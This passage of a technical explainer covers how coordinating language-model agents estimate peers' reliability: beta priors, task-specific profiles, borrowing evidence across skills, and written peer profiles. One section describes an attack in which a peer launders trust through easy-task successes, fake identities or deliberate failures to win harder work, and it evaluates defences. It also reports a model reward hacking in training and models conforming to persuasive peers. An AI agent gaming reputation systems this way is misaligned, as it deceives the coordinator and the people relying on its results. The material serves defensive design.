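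Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use a realistic prior and rank by the resulting mean. If earlier peers were mostly about 70% reliable, the coordinator might start each new peer at α = 14 and β = 6, which counts as much as twenty past outcomes. A's mean then becomes 23/30, or 0.767, and B's becomes 94/120, or 0.783, so B ranks higher without any penalty. A penalty is a cruder way to get this effect when the coordinator hasn't seen enough peers to know what is typical. It also makes sense when the coordinator is about to send one peer a large batch of unchecked work, since a mistake about that peer would affect the whole batch.

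Theory offers some support for caution when the coordinator can't add to its record. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared rules that rank options by their average result, by that average minus a margin for uncertainty, or by the average plus that margin. All three have nearly the same worst-case *regret*, which is how much worse a choice is than the best one available, and none is best in every situation. Subtracting the margin works well if the record has plenty of evidence about at least one good option, whereas adding it requires plenty of evidence about all the worse ones. The condition for subtracting is easier to meet, especially with many options. Subtracting also suits most coordinators' records, because coordinators tend to send more work to peers that have done well.

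In a live system, however, the penalty can stop the coordinator from learning. A newcomer with a uniform prior has a score of 0.36 at γ = 0.5. If another peer has a long record of 60% success, the newcomer never gets a task, so its score never changes, even if it is 95% reliable. Bonuses for trying uncertain peers are meant to prevent this.

The best way to set γ is to replay old tasks that several peers attempted, using different values of γ, and compare how much harm the resulting errors do. Some designs are much stricter than γ = 0.5. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for high-stakes decisions. This lower bound is about 0.60 for A and 0.71 for B. Even a peer that has never failed needs 35 tasks to reach 0.9, so a rule this strict suits a coordinator that has other options while the evidence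 accumulates, such as paying for a check.

### Why one score per peer misleads

So far, θ has been a single number for each agent. Qiao simulated two agents for which that assumption fails badly. One succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and the other does the reverse. If 60% of the tasks are easy, their overall success rates are 64% and 51%. A coordinator with one score per agent sends every task to the first agent and gets 64% right, while one that separates easy tasks from hard ones gets 90% right. More data doesn't help the first coordinator, because it only makes the estimates of the overall rates more precise, so the coordinator's regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

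Real models differ in this way, though not always by enough to matter. Qiao tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 200 programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the 112 easier ones and Claude 89.5%, but on the 88 harder ones GPT-4o solved 38.0% and Claude 56.5%. Qiao argues that a single score would fail here. By these figures, though, Claude's overall rate is 75% and GPT-4o's is 68%, so a coordinator with one score for each model would use Claude for everything. Sending the easier problems to GPT-4o instead would raise the success rate by only about one percentage point.

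*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports a larger difference, of 31 percentage points on clarity, between agent configurations with similar overall scores. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) scored 15 model services on general benchmark skills and on the operations an agent performs during a job, such as keeping track of its state and recovering from errors. The two sets of scores ranked the models differently. Both sets together predicted results on banking tasks better than the benchmark scores alone, even for model families not used to fit the prediction.

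In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) sorted user prompts into 30 types and calculated how often each model won head-to-head comparisons within each type. Leaving out the task type made predictions of the winner less accurate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gu's regression had no term for a model being better at one type of task than another, so task type may have helped mainly by predicting when users would call a tie.

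Splitting the record leaves less evidence for each group. If B's 100 tasks were spread evenly over twelve groups, each group would have about eight, and a typical standard deviation would rise from 0.04 to about 0.12. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had this problem when it divided its questions by category. Each category had 77–88 questions, but in some categories a given model had written as few as five, so the paper treats its category results as exploratory.

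The value of a split depends on how large the differences are. A gap like the one between Qiao's simulated agents, 90% against 25%, shows up after a handful of tasks per peer. A gap of ten points, such as 85% against 75%, takes well over a hundred tasks each to establish with reasonable confidence. A coordinator should therefore start with a few broad groups in which it expects peers to differ a lot. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an alternative to fixed groups, which rates every task on 18 kinds of demand and predicts success from a model's ability on each. This method depends on sharing evidence between skills.

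### How CADMAS-CTX chooses a peer

Qiao's CADMAS-CTX combines the beta estimate, the penalty and task-specific groups. Most tasks in Qiao's experiments fell into three or four of its twelve groups per skill, which differ in difficulty, dependency and tool use. The system has no permanent coordinator, and a task goes through these steps:

1. A tagger labels the task with a skill and a group. Among the agents that list that skill, the one with the highest score μ − 0.5σ becomes the coordinator for this task.
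2. The coordinator splits the task into sub-tasks and tags each one.
3. For each sub-task, it calculates the same score for itself and for every eligible peer. It delegates only if the best peer's score beats its own by more than 0.05. If B in the table above were coordinating, it would keep the work, because A's lead is only 0.008.
4. A fixed judge marks the result right or wrong, and the coordinator adds 1 to the α or β of whoever did the work, in that group only.

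A new peer's own claim sets the prior. If the peer claims a success rate of q, the system sets α = κq and β = κ(1 − q), where κ is the number of observations the claim is worth. Real outcomes soon outweigh a false claim, but the penalty barely lowers the score before they arrive. With κ = 2, a newcomer that claims 99% starts with a score of 0.96, ahead of both A and B, because a beta distribution with a mean so close to 1 has little spread and so the penalty is small. One failure then cuts its score to 0.54. The system has to learn this again in every group, and each agent has to learn it separately because agents don't share their records. A coordinator could prevent most of these failures by capping q at the success rate of a typical newcomer.

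### What CADMAS-CTX achieved

Qiao tested CADMAS-CTX on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Three agents running on GPT-4o (a web searcher, a programmer and a generalist) attempted 165 tasks in each of five runs. CADMAS-CTX got 44.2% right, compared with 38.1% for static profiles with one score per skill and 35.4% for AutoGen, a framework in which the agents worked through a group chat. It made 5.1 model calls per task, compared with AutoGen's 18.4. It did no better than static profiles on the easiest level, but on the hardest it solved 18.0% of tasks, while static profiles solved 5.1%.

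Those figures aren't quite consistent. Qiao gives 54 tasks at level 1, 25 at level 2 and 86 at level 3. With those counts and the reported rates for levels 1 and 3, the overall rate would be at most 40.4% even if the team had solved every level 2 task. Swapping the counts for levels 2 and 3 would make the reported 44.2% possible, but the result for the hardest level would then be based on only 25 tasks.

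The second test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from GitHub. The team had two agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one set up for quick local edits and the other for work across a whole codebase. Simple text rules sorted about 185 issues as isolated and 115 as chained, meaning that some steps depend on earlier ones. The table gives the share of issues resolved, averaged over five runs:

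| Method | Isolated | Chained | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per skill | 32.1% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| Separate groups, no penalty | 32.8% | 18.2% | 26.5% |
| CADMAS-CTX | 33.5% | 24.8% | 31.4% |

Nearly all the improvement is on chained issues, which went to the quick editor under static profiles because it had done well on isolated ones. Separate groups and the penalty both seem to help. The reported totals are slightly off here too. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 30.2% for CADMAS-CTX and 23.0% for static profiles, a gain of about seven points instead of nine.

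Wrong task labels reduce the benefit gradually. The text rules were right on about 85% of the 50 issues that Qiao checked by hand. The system resolved 32.8% of issues with perfect labels, 29.5% with 70% accuracy, and 21.8% with 50% accuracy, which is about the same as with static profiles. A simple explanation is that at 70% accuracy the groups still differ in the right direction, while at 50% the labels are random and both groups have the same mix of tasks. Qiao instead credits the penalty, arguing that mislabelled tasks make a group's estimate more uncertain, but σ shrinks as observations accumulate, whether their labels are right or wrong.

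Using too many groups also lowered accuracy. On GAIA, it fell from 44.2% with three groups to 39.5% with twelve, still slightly above the accuracy with static profiles.

Qiao also sketches a proof that regret per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. The sketch relies on results for rules that keep trying uncertain options, but CADMAS-CTX avoids uncertain options. It can permanently stop using a good peer after a few unlucky failures, so the guarantee doesn't hold without added exploration.

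Both models date from 2024 and were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in April 2026. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The size of the gain depends on how much performance differs between easy and hard tasks, and in stronger models that gap may be smaller or may shift to harder work. The results are good evidence that task-specific profiles can help a team with uneven skills, but not that the six- and nine-point gains would recur elsewhere.

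### Testing the estimates

A profile makes predictions, so the coordinator can test it. Before each task it should store the chosen peer's μ, and afterwards compare it with the outcome. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. If a peer's true reliability is θ and the profile predicts μ, the expected score is

θ(1 − μ)² + (1 − θ)μ² = (μ − θ)² + θ(1 − θ).

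The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the score is lowest when μ = θ. A score with this property is *proper*, meaning that overestimating and underestimating θ both make it worse. The test should use μ as the prediction, not the penalised score, which is deliberately too low.

In the earlier table, A got 18 of 20 coding tasks right, 9 of 20 retrieval tasks and 12 of 20 mathematics tasks, or 65% overall. Suppose these rates are its true reliabilities. A profile that always predicts 65% matches A's overall success rate but is 25 points too low on coding and 20 too high on retrieval. Its expected Brier score is 0.228, compared with 0.193 for separate predictions for each kind of task. A coordinator can use the same comparison to decide how finely to divide the record. For example, it can keep both a three-group and a twelve-group profile and use whichever scores better on new tasks.

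Checking each group separately also shows where the errors are. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) sorted agents' predictions of their own success into ten bands and measured the average gap between predicted and actual success. The gap was 0.087 overall, but 0.051 on easy tasks and 0.132 on hard ones. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) uses this kind of measure and the Brier score to test agents that design mechanical parts. The agents state how confident they are that a part is finished, and software checks its geometry exactly. The same measures can test a coordinator's predictions about its peers.

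These checks need a fair number of tasks. If a profile predicts 80% and the peer gets 13 of the next 20 right, the shortfall could easily be chance. The coordinator also needs to assign some of the tasks at random. Otherwise it tests only the peers it chose, whose reliability it is more likely to have overestimated, and never finds out which of the others it has underrated.

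## Borrowing evidence from one skill to judge another

Suppose the coordinator gets a new kind of task, answering questions about insurance policies. B has tried three of these and got two right, and A and C have tried none. B has also got 17 out of 20 ordinary retrieval tasks right. That record must be some evidence of how B will do on insurance policies, but a peer that finds facts in contracts may still misread a policy, so the retrieval results shouldn't count in full.

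Splitting the record by skill leaves many tallies this short, so the coordinator needs a way to use evidence from related skills without counting it as direct evidence.

### Partial pooling

The documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, compares ways to estimate the batting ability of 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. With *no pooling*, each player's estimate comes only from his own record, while with *complete pooling*, every player gets the same estimate. *Partial pooling*, a standard compromise in statistics, pulls each player's estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when the players seem alike or the player's record is short.

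Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in 45 at-bats, a rate of 0.40, while the group average was 0.27. Partial pooling estimated his rate at 0.32, and he hit 0.35 over the rest of the season. Across all 18 players, the root-mean-square error in predicting later rates was about 0.069 for the raw early rates and 0.042 for the partly pooled estimates. The group average alone would have predicted the later rates just as well, because these players differed little in ability. Individual estimates become worthwhile when the differences are larger.

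*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling for testing language models. Partial pooling gives steadier estimates than full pooling or no pooling, particularly when some items have far more observations than others. A coordinator's record is nearly always uneven in this way because peers that do well get more of the work.

A coordinator can pull B's policy score towards other peers' results on policies, as in the baseball example, or towards B's own results on other skills. Borrowing from B's other skills uses more information about B but is easier to exploit.

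### A formula for borrowing across skills

A June 2026 study of trust between language-model agents puts the whole range of choices into one formula. Let n_{i,j} be the number of outcomes recorded for peer i on skill j, and o_{i,j} the peer's average score on them, from 0 to 1. The estimate for peer i on skill k is

τ_{i,k} = Σ_j W_{k,j} n_{i,j} o_{i,j} / Σ_j W_{k,j} n_{i,j},

where the sums run over all skills. The weight W_{k,j} sets how much an outcome on skill j counts towards the score for skill k, and the full table of weights is the *coupling matrix*. An outcome on skill k itself always has a weight of 1.

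If every other weight is 0, the formula gives a separate score for each skill. If every weight is 1, it gives one global score, which the coordinator uses for everything. In between, the researchers give a weight β, the coupling strength, to skills in the same related group and 0 to the rest. With β = 0.1, B's score for insurance policies is

(2 + 0.1 × 17) / (3 + 0.1 × 20) = 3.7 / 5 = 0.74.

B's twenty retrieval outcomes count as two here. Its separate score would be 0.67, and lumping both kinds of task together would give 0.83.

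The researchers also tried *adaptive coupling*, which multiplies β by the correlation between two skills across peers and borrows no evidence when that correlation is negative. In the coordinator's original table, the best coder, A, was the worst at retrieval, so adaptive coupling would borrow nothing between those two skills. But three peers are far too few to estimate a correlation, so a coordinator with a small team would have to get the weights from another source.

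### When borrowing helps

To find out when borrowing helps, the researchers simulated twelve agents with four skills in two related pairs. They measured regret as the gap in true ability between the best agent for a skill and the one the coordinator chose, averaged over skills. When two agents' abilities typically differed by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each agent had one outcome per skill, regret was 0.176 with separate scores and 0.107 with borrowing.

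This gain appeared only when agents varied, evidence was sparse and skills were correlated. When the agents were much alike, one global score was enough. As outcomes accumulated, separate scores for each skill came to work as well as borrowing. When skills were uncorrelated, borrowing at a fixed strength made the choices slightly worse, adding 0.018 to regret, while adaptive coupling did not make them worse.

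A coupling strength of 0.1 gave nearly all of the benefit. One plausible reason is that short pass/fail records produce many ties. If five agents have each passed their only task, even a tiny weight on a related skill ranks them, and a larger weight may not change the ranking.

Real models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 between scores on eight benchmarks for models released from 2019 to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

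Neither figure applies directly to a team of peers. Both samples mix weak models with strong ones, and a weak model tends to do badly at everything. Among peers of similar strength, the correlations could be much lower. In Krakauer's analysis by period, the average correlation was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The 0.43 figure is based on only four models.

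### Deciding from existing logs

A coordinator can check whether skill-specific scores are worthwhile before it builds anything. The June 2026 study's test uses logs in which every peer has attempted the same tasks, and calculates three averages:

1. the score from sending everything to the peer with the best overall record,
2. the score from using the best peer for each skill,
3. the score from using the best peer for each individual task, which no real coordinator could know in advance.

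The test recommends skill-specific scores if the second average beats the first by at least 0.03 and the third beats it by at least 0.05. The researchers chose these thresholds as the smallest gains worth having. They also require different peers to be best at different skills, which is redundant because the second average can't beat the first if one peer is best at everything.

In the coordinator's original table, C has the best overall record and gets 40 of 60 tasks right. Using A for coding, B for retrieval and C for mathematics gets 54 of 60 right, which raises the success rate by 0.23, so the coordinator should keep separate scores for each skill.

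Real agents were much less specialised. The researchers applied the test to published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday jobs in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The 14 agents combined different software designs with older base models such as GPT-4o, and all had attempted the same 168 tasks. The researchers grouped these tasks by main app into seven skills. The best single agent had a mean score of 0.743. Choosing an agent by skill raised the mean score to 0.784 and the share of tasks fully completed from 48.8% to 54.2%. Choosing the best agent for every task would have raised them to 0.933 and 79.8%, so most of the possible gain depended on differences that the seven skills didn't capture. On a harder set of 380 tasks, choosing by skill raised the mean score by only 0.010.

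Even the gain of 0.041 may be too high. The test picks the best agent for each skill and then scores it on the same tasks, so an agent that was merely lucky on a skill raises the average. Luck has more room in short tallies, and the gains do follow that pattern:

| AppWorld tasks | Outcomes per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain from choosing by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third of the difficulty scale | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
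| Middle | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Hardest | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| All three levels together | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Separate, harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to the correlations, since agents have less to gain from specialising when one agent's skills rise and fall together. That may be part of the explanation, but short tallies also lower the measured correlations, because noise hides the link between two skills. A coordinator can separate the two explanations by using half of the tasks to choose the best peer for each skill and the other half to score that peer. Some of the 0.041 would probably remain under this test.

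Designers of school tests have long had to decide whether a pupil's marks for separate topics mean anything beyond the total. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) compares the mean squared error of three estimates of a pupil's true score on a topic: the topic mark, a prediction from the total, and a combination of both. This comparison is also better for a coordinator, because it counts noise in a score as error instead of giving the score credit for picking out lucky peers.

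### How an easy skill can set the score for a hard one

Borrowing also lets a peer gain trust on hard tasks by succeeding at easy ones, which the researchers call laundering. Laundering works because of how the formula treats a peer that has never attempted the hard skill.

Suppose an agent has completed B note-taking tasks with an average score of o, and no phone tasks. Its estimated score for phone tasks is

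(β × B × o + 0) / (β × B + 0) = o.

β and B cancel, so if the agent has completed one note-taking task correctly, its phone score is a perfect 1.0, and another thousand successes wouldn't change it. An honest newcomer whose first task happened to be easy would also go to the top of the list for phone tasks.

The researchers tested the attack on the AppWorld agents, using note-taking as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target. Across the honest agents, scores on the two skills correlated at 0.86, and the log test showed a gain of 0.19 from choosing by skill, so a careful coordinator would borrow evidence from one to judge the other. The researchers then added an agent that was perfect at note-taking and useless at phone tasks. The formula assigned it the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94.

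The attack also worked after only eight note-taking tasks for an agent that had escaped a bad record by registering under a new name. Splitting 24 such tasks among up to six fake identities worked as well. The attack failed for an agent with a partial record on phone tasks, because its real failures there lowered its estimate. The false record also made the log test misleading. Including the attacker's notes score in the comparison turned the gain of 0.19 into a loss of 0.06, which would have led the coordinator to stop choosing by skill.

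The algebra shows that the attack works at any positive coupling strength β. The reported results give a minimum of 0.05, probably because that was the smallest positive value tested. At zero, the attacking agent's phone score is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't win. At 0.001 its score is already 1.0, while the honest agents' scores have barely moved from their own phone records. Lowering β therefore doesn't prevent the attack unless the coordinator stops borrowing evidence altogether.

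The amount of easy evidence does matter once the agent starts work. The researchers calculated regret from a fixed record, but a live coordinator would see the first phone task fail. With β = 0.1, that failure would lower the score of an agent with one easy success to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. An agent with 24 easy successes would only drop to 0.71 and might keep the job. Extra easy successes help an attacker survive later failures, though they don't help it win its first phone task.

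Late feedback makes this worse. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes the same weakness in online markets, where a seller can build a reputation on small honest sales and then cheat on very large ones. In the paper's simulated market, buyers learned only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and sellers could defeat several published reputation systems. Weighting each outcome by the value at stake would address the mismatch between small and large sales. It would help less against an agent that uses its record on notes to win phone work of equal value.

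### Which defences work

With the coupling strength at 0.1, most of the obvious defences failed:

| Defence | Regret on phone tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of easy outcomes that count | 0.94 | One is enough |
| Cap the borrowed contribution | 0.94 | The formula still gives an agent with no phone record its full notes score |
| Adaptive coupling | 0.94 | The two skills really are correlated among honest agents |
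| Detect agents with a perfect easy record and no phone record | 0.94 | Detection alone doesn't change who gets the work |
| Refuse to borrow without direct evidence | 0 | The attacker has no phone score |

Adaptive coupling fails because it uses the correlation between two skills as the rate for converting evidence about one into evidence about the other. A correlation of 0.86 between notes and phone scores means that agents with better notes scores than their rivals also tend to have better phone scores, but an agent may still do worse on phone tasks than on notes. Suppose agents that can handle phone tasks pass a given notes task 98% of the time, and agents that can't handle them pass it 90% of the time. A coordinator that starts out 50% sure that a newcomer can handle phone tasks should be only about 52% sure after seeing it pass that notes task once.

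The detector caught every attacker in the experiment and flagged no honest agents. But every honest agent had attempted phone tasks. In a working system, an honest newcomer that had done well on notes but had not yet tried a phone task would look exactly like an attacker.

Borrowing evidence only after a peer has at least one outcome on the target skill stopped the pure attack without lowering the honest gain of 0.19. However, this rule withholds borrowed evidence from the peers about which the coordinator has the least evidence. A and C would have no score for insurance policies, and the coordinator would need another way to give them a first task.

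An attacker can also get past the rule by attempting one phone task and failing it. Borrowing then resumes, and with 24 easy successes the agent's score is

(0.1 × 24 + 0) / (0.1 × 24 + 1) = 2.4 / 3.4 ≈ 0.71.

The agent has failed the only phone task it ever tried, yet it now ranks above any honest peer with an estimate below 0.71.

Beating the strong AppWorld agents took more effort. After one deliberate failure, an attacker needed 64 easy successes to take over the phone work. After two or more failures, 64 weren't enough. The formula gives the attacker scores of 0.86 and 0.76 in those two cases, so the best honest agent's estimate must have been between them. That is surprisingly low, since a regret of 0.94 implies that the best agent's true score was at least 0.94. Borrowing evidence from a good phone specialist's weaker skills had apparently lowered its estimate, which made the attack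 easier.

In general, an attacker with one failure needs more than h / (β(1 − h)) easy successes to beat an honest estimate of h. At β = 0.1, this threshold is 40 against an honest peer at 0.8 but only 15 against one at 0.6, so the rule protects less when the honest peers are weaker.

A coordinator can make the attack harder by requiring more direct outcomes. If it requires five, an attacker that fails all five needs more than 75 easy successes to beat a peer with a score of 0.6. A limit on easy outcomes also becomes useful again, because the amount of borrowed evidence no longer cancels out of the score. With five failures and at most 24 easy successes counted, the attacker's score can't exceed 2.4/7.4, or about 0.32. But the formula still gives a perfect score to a peer that happens to pass its only phone task, with or without borrowing.

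### Shrinking towards a population average

The cancellation happens because the formula starts with no expectation about a new peer. If the coordinator begins instead with the average reliability of its peers on the target skill, there is always something for borrowed evidence to outweigh. Let φ be that average and κ the number of outcomes it counts for, as in Stan's baseball model. With s successes in n direct outcomes and e successes in m outcomes on a related skill, the estimate becomes

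(κφ + s + βe) / (κ + n + βm).

For a peer with no direct outcomes, this reduces to (κφ + βe) / (κ + βm), which still depends on both β and the amount of evidence. The table uses β = 0.1 and a starting average of 70% that counts for 20 outcomes. In the last column, the borrowed evidence counts for at most two outcomes in total.

| Peer's record | Original formula | With population average | With average and cap |
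|---|---|---|---|
| 1 easy success, no phone tasks | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 24 easy successes, no phone tasks | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 24 easy successes, 1 phone failure | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 easy successes, no phone tasks | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| No easy tasks, 20 of 24 phone tasks right | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With the starting average, one easy success moves the estimate by less than half a percentage point. A patient attacker can still raise its score with a thousand easy successes, so the coordinator also needs the cap. The cap was useless under the original formula, but it works here because the starting average stays at full weight. With both the average and the cap, the honest specialist in the last row ranks first.

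However, a newcomer that can't do phone tasks at all still starts at about 0.70. If the coordinator accepts peers from strangers, φ should be the average for such newcomers, which may be much lower than the average for established peers.

Shrinking doesn't improve every estimate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, derive when it lowers the expected squared error. With a uniform prior and ten outcomes, it helps if the true reliability is between about 14% and 86%. With a stronger starting value, the 70% average above, and ten direct outcomes, their formula gives a typical error that falls from 0.14 to 0.05 for a peer that is 70% reliable but rises from 0.07 to 0.17 for one that is 95% reliable. A coordinator that shrinks estimates this strongly will be slow to recognise an exceptional newcomer.

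Wu and colleagues also tested the idea on agents that revise their own stored instructions, using either a smoothed or a raw success rate to decide when to change them. They used 40 financial tasks and two DeepSeek models. In the researchers' own software, agents using the smoothed rate solved 28 tasks with either model, while agents using the raw rate solved 15 with one and 18 with the other. In another team's software, both methods solved 21 tasks with one model, and with the other the smoothed rate led 26 to 23. Many of the raw-rate runs in the first comparison had stopped before producing a valid answer, so better estimates may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

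The data may not determine how heavily to weight the average. Even with 18 players and 45 attempts each, Stan's 80% interval for κ ran from about 25 to 225. A coordinator with three peers will have to pick a value and check it against later outcomes. It can do better if it knows something about the group a newcomer belongs to. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Trust Model based on Reputation and Group Behaviour* (Teacy, Jennings and colleagues, 2008) presents a model that learns from how groups of agents behave. It predicted performance up to twice as accurately as an earlier trust model. Language-model peers that run on the same base model are an obvious group.

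Qiao's CADMAS-CTX combines a starting value with a small, fixed amount of borrowed evidence. When a peer has no outcomes in a group of tasks, the system adds the equivalent of up to two outcomes from a neighbouring group. If it borrows m outcomes and the peer's true reliability differs by Δ between the two groups, the bias after n direct outcomes is at most Δ × m / (m + n). For a peer that succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, two borrowed outcomes could still bias the estimate by up to 13 percentage points after eight direct outcomes. The starting value comes from the peer's own claim, so a peer with an inflated claim and a clean record on easy tasks would also start near the top for hard tasks.

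## Having the language model use the record

Ordinary code could use the estimates described so far to pick a peer. But code that uses only past results would not detect that B's answer today quotes a clause from a superseded draft. A language model coordinator can read B's answer as well as B's record. Ideally, it would usually accept B's retrieval work but overrule B in this case.

By default, language models don't combine the record of past interactions well with their peers' current answers. One remedy is to have the model write a profile of its peers before it sees those answers. Another is to keep the record as numbers and use those numbers to alter the model's internal activity while it reads.

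### Models that ignore history

*Epistemic Context Learning* tests whether models use a peer's history at all. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on mathematics and coding questions, rewarding them for correct final answers. With each question, the model saw answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong, along with both peers' answers to five earlier questions.

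Qwen solved 64.9% of the mathematics questions without its peers, 73.0% when it saw their answers, and 86.5% when it also saw their reasoning. A model could make these gains while ignoring the history, by judging the current answers on their merits.

The researchers used a *swap test* to find out. At test time only, the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer and the peer with the bad record gave the right one. A model that relied on the record would follow the wrong peer, so its accuracy should fall sharply. In an *all-wrong test*, both peers gave wrong answers. These are the results when the models saw the peers' reasoning:

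| Model and task | No peers | One peer right, as in training | Peers swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen, coding | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, mathematics | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Llama, coding | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the peers made little difference, so the models had mostly learned to choose the more convincing answer, whoever gave it. Even when they saw just the answers, the swap changed accuracy by only −11 to +8 points.

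In the all-wrong test with answers only, Qwen's mathematics score collapsed to 5.4%, although the version trained without peers had solved 64.9%. The researchers attribute this to conformity. The model's training may have encouraged it, because one of the two peers was always right, so the model never needed an answer that neither had given.

The reported percentages are all consistent with test sets of 37 mathematics questions and 74 coding questions. In mathematics, a five-point change is therefore only two questions, but the drop from 73.0% to 5.4% is 25 questions.

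### Writing the profile first

The paper's remedy, ECL for short, splits the work into two stages:

1. The model reads only the history and writes a profile of the peers.
2. The model reads this profile, the current question and the peers' current answers, and then gives its own answer. It no longer sees the history itself.

The model writes the profile before seeing the current answer, so a persuasive answer can't influence the profile. Separating these two steps helped even without training. When the untrained Qwen model saw only the peers' answers, its coding score rose from 50.0% to 75.7%.

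The first stage is harder to train because the final answer is weak evidence of the profile's quality. The model may answer correctly despite a bad profile or wrongly despite a good one. The researchers therefore had the model end its profile by naming the most trustworthy peer, and gave it a reward of 1 for naming the reliable one and 0 otherwise. They still rewarded the second stage for a correct answer. Qwen then solved every question in both test sets when it could see the peers' reasoning. In mathematics, it had solved 94.6% when both stages were rewarded only for the final answer, and 86.5% with a single stage.

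With answers only, adding the same reward to a single stage lowered Qwen's accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 55.4% in coding. In a single stage, the model sees the history and the current answers together, and in training the peer with the good record was always right about the current question too. The model could therefore earn the reward by deciding which current answer looked right and naming the peer who gave it, which the researchers call reward hacking.

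Their account explains why the reward failed to teach the model to use history, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy dropped. Accuracy may also have dropped because naming a peer early commits the model to that peer's answer before it has worked through the question.

### How much written profiles help

The researchers then tested eight larger models with four peers and five past questions. In the *natural* setting, the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much smaller models, all trying to answer correctly. In the *adversarial* setting, all four peers ran on the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. One always argued for the right answer, while the other three argued for wrong ones.

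The table averages the reported scores over the eight models, with and without the peers' reasoning. It uses the version of ECL that names the most trustworthy peer. Only the two smallest models had extra training.

| Setting | Questions | Current answers only | With a profile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | General knowledge | 80.2% | 83.2% | 3.0 points |
| Natural | Graduate-level science | 80.9% | 84.1% | 3.1 points |
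| Adversarial | General knowledge | 81.2% | 89.9% | 8.8 points |
| Adversarial | Graduate-level science | 74.7% | 81.9% | 7.2 points |

Profiles helped most when the bad peers were persuasive. In the adversarial setting, the trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model got 90.0% of the general-knowledge questions right when it was given a profile and the peers' reasoning. An untrained Qwen model almost eight times as large got 81.1% without the history.

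In the natural setting, when Gemini 3 Flash saw only the peers' answers, its science score was lower with a profile (85.0%) than without one (92.5%). The researchers suggest that the two Gemini models gained little because the strong peer was also Gemini 3 Flash, so its answers added nothing new. That doesn't explain why the score fell, but the drop was only three questions.

The test sets had 90 general-knowledge questions and 40 science questions. A score of 85% on 40 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 93%, so the results for any one model are weak evidence. The average gains across the eight models are more convincing, although all eight answered the same questions.

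Both settings also always included a strong peer that remained the best choice from one question to the next. Naming one most trustworthy peer works in that case, but a team with mixed skills, like the one in the running example, would need a profile of how well each peer does each kind of task.

### A history without correct answers

The example history printed in the paper gives the question, the options and each peer's choice for every past round, but not the correct answer. ECL therefore relies on the model to judge which peers were right without a reference answer. Models doing this tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

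The adversarial setting makes it fairly easy to judge which peer is reliable. The reliable peer was right on all five past questions and the others were wrong on all five, so one question the model can answer with certainty is enough to identify the reliable peer. If a model could answer 40% of questions with certainty, and those answers were correct, at least one of the five would be such a question in 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of histories.

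The three strongest models tested on identifying the reliable peer did so 85–100% of the time. The trained Qwen 3-8B model did so only 40–42% of the time on the science questions, compared with 25% for guessing. When it saw only the peers' answers, it got 75.0% of questions right after naming the reliable peer and 33.3% after naming another.

The method is thus weakest on questions the coordinator can't judge, which is where the coordinator most needs a record. A coordinator that stores outcome labels should include them in the history. Most of the first stage then becomes counting, which ordinary code can do.

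### What a swap costs once history counts

The researchers repeated the swap test on models using ECL, and this time accuracy did fall sharply. They count the fall as a success, since it shows that the models now rely on the record. It also means that a peer with a good record can mislead them. The table covers general-knowledge questions in the adversarial setting, with peers' answers only and a free-form profile:

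| Model | Current answers only | With a profile | With a profile, after a swap | Break-even swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 27% |
| Qwen 3-8B, trained | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% | 60% |
| Qwen 3-4B, trained | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% | 67% |

After the swap, Gemini 3 Flash did far worse than the 85.6% it got with no peers. GPT-5-mini, which had gained little before the swap, also lost little. The researchers suggest that it checks a trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge more than the other models do.

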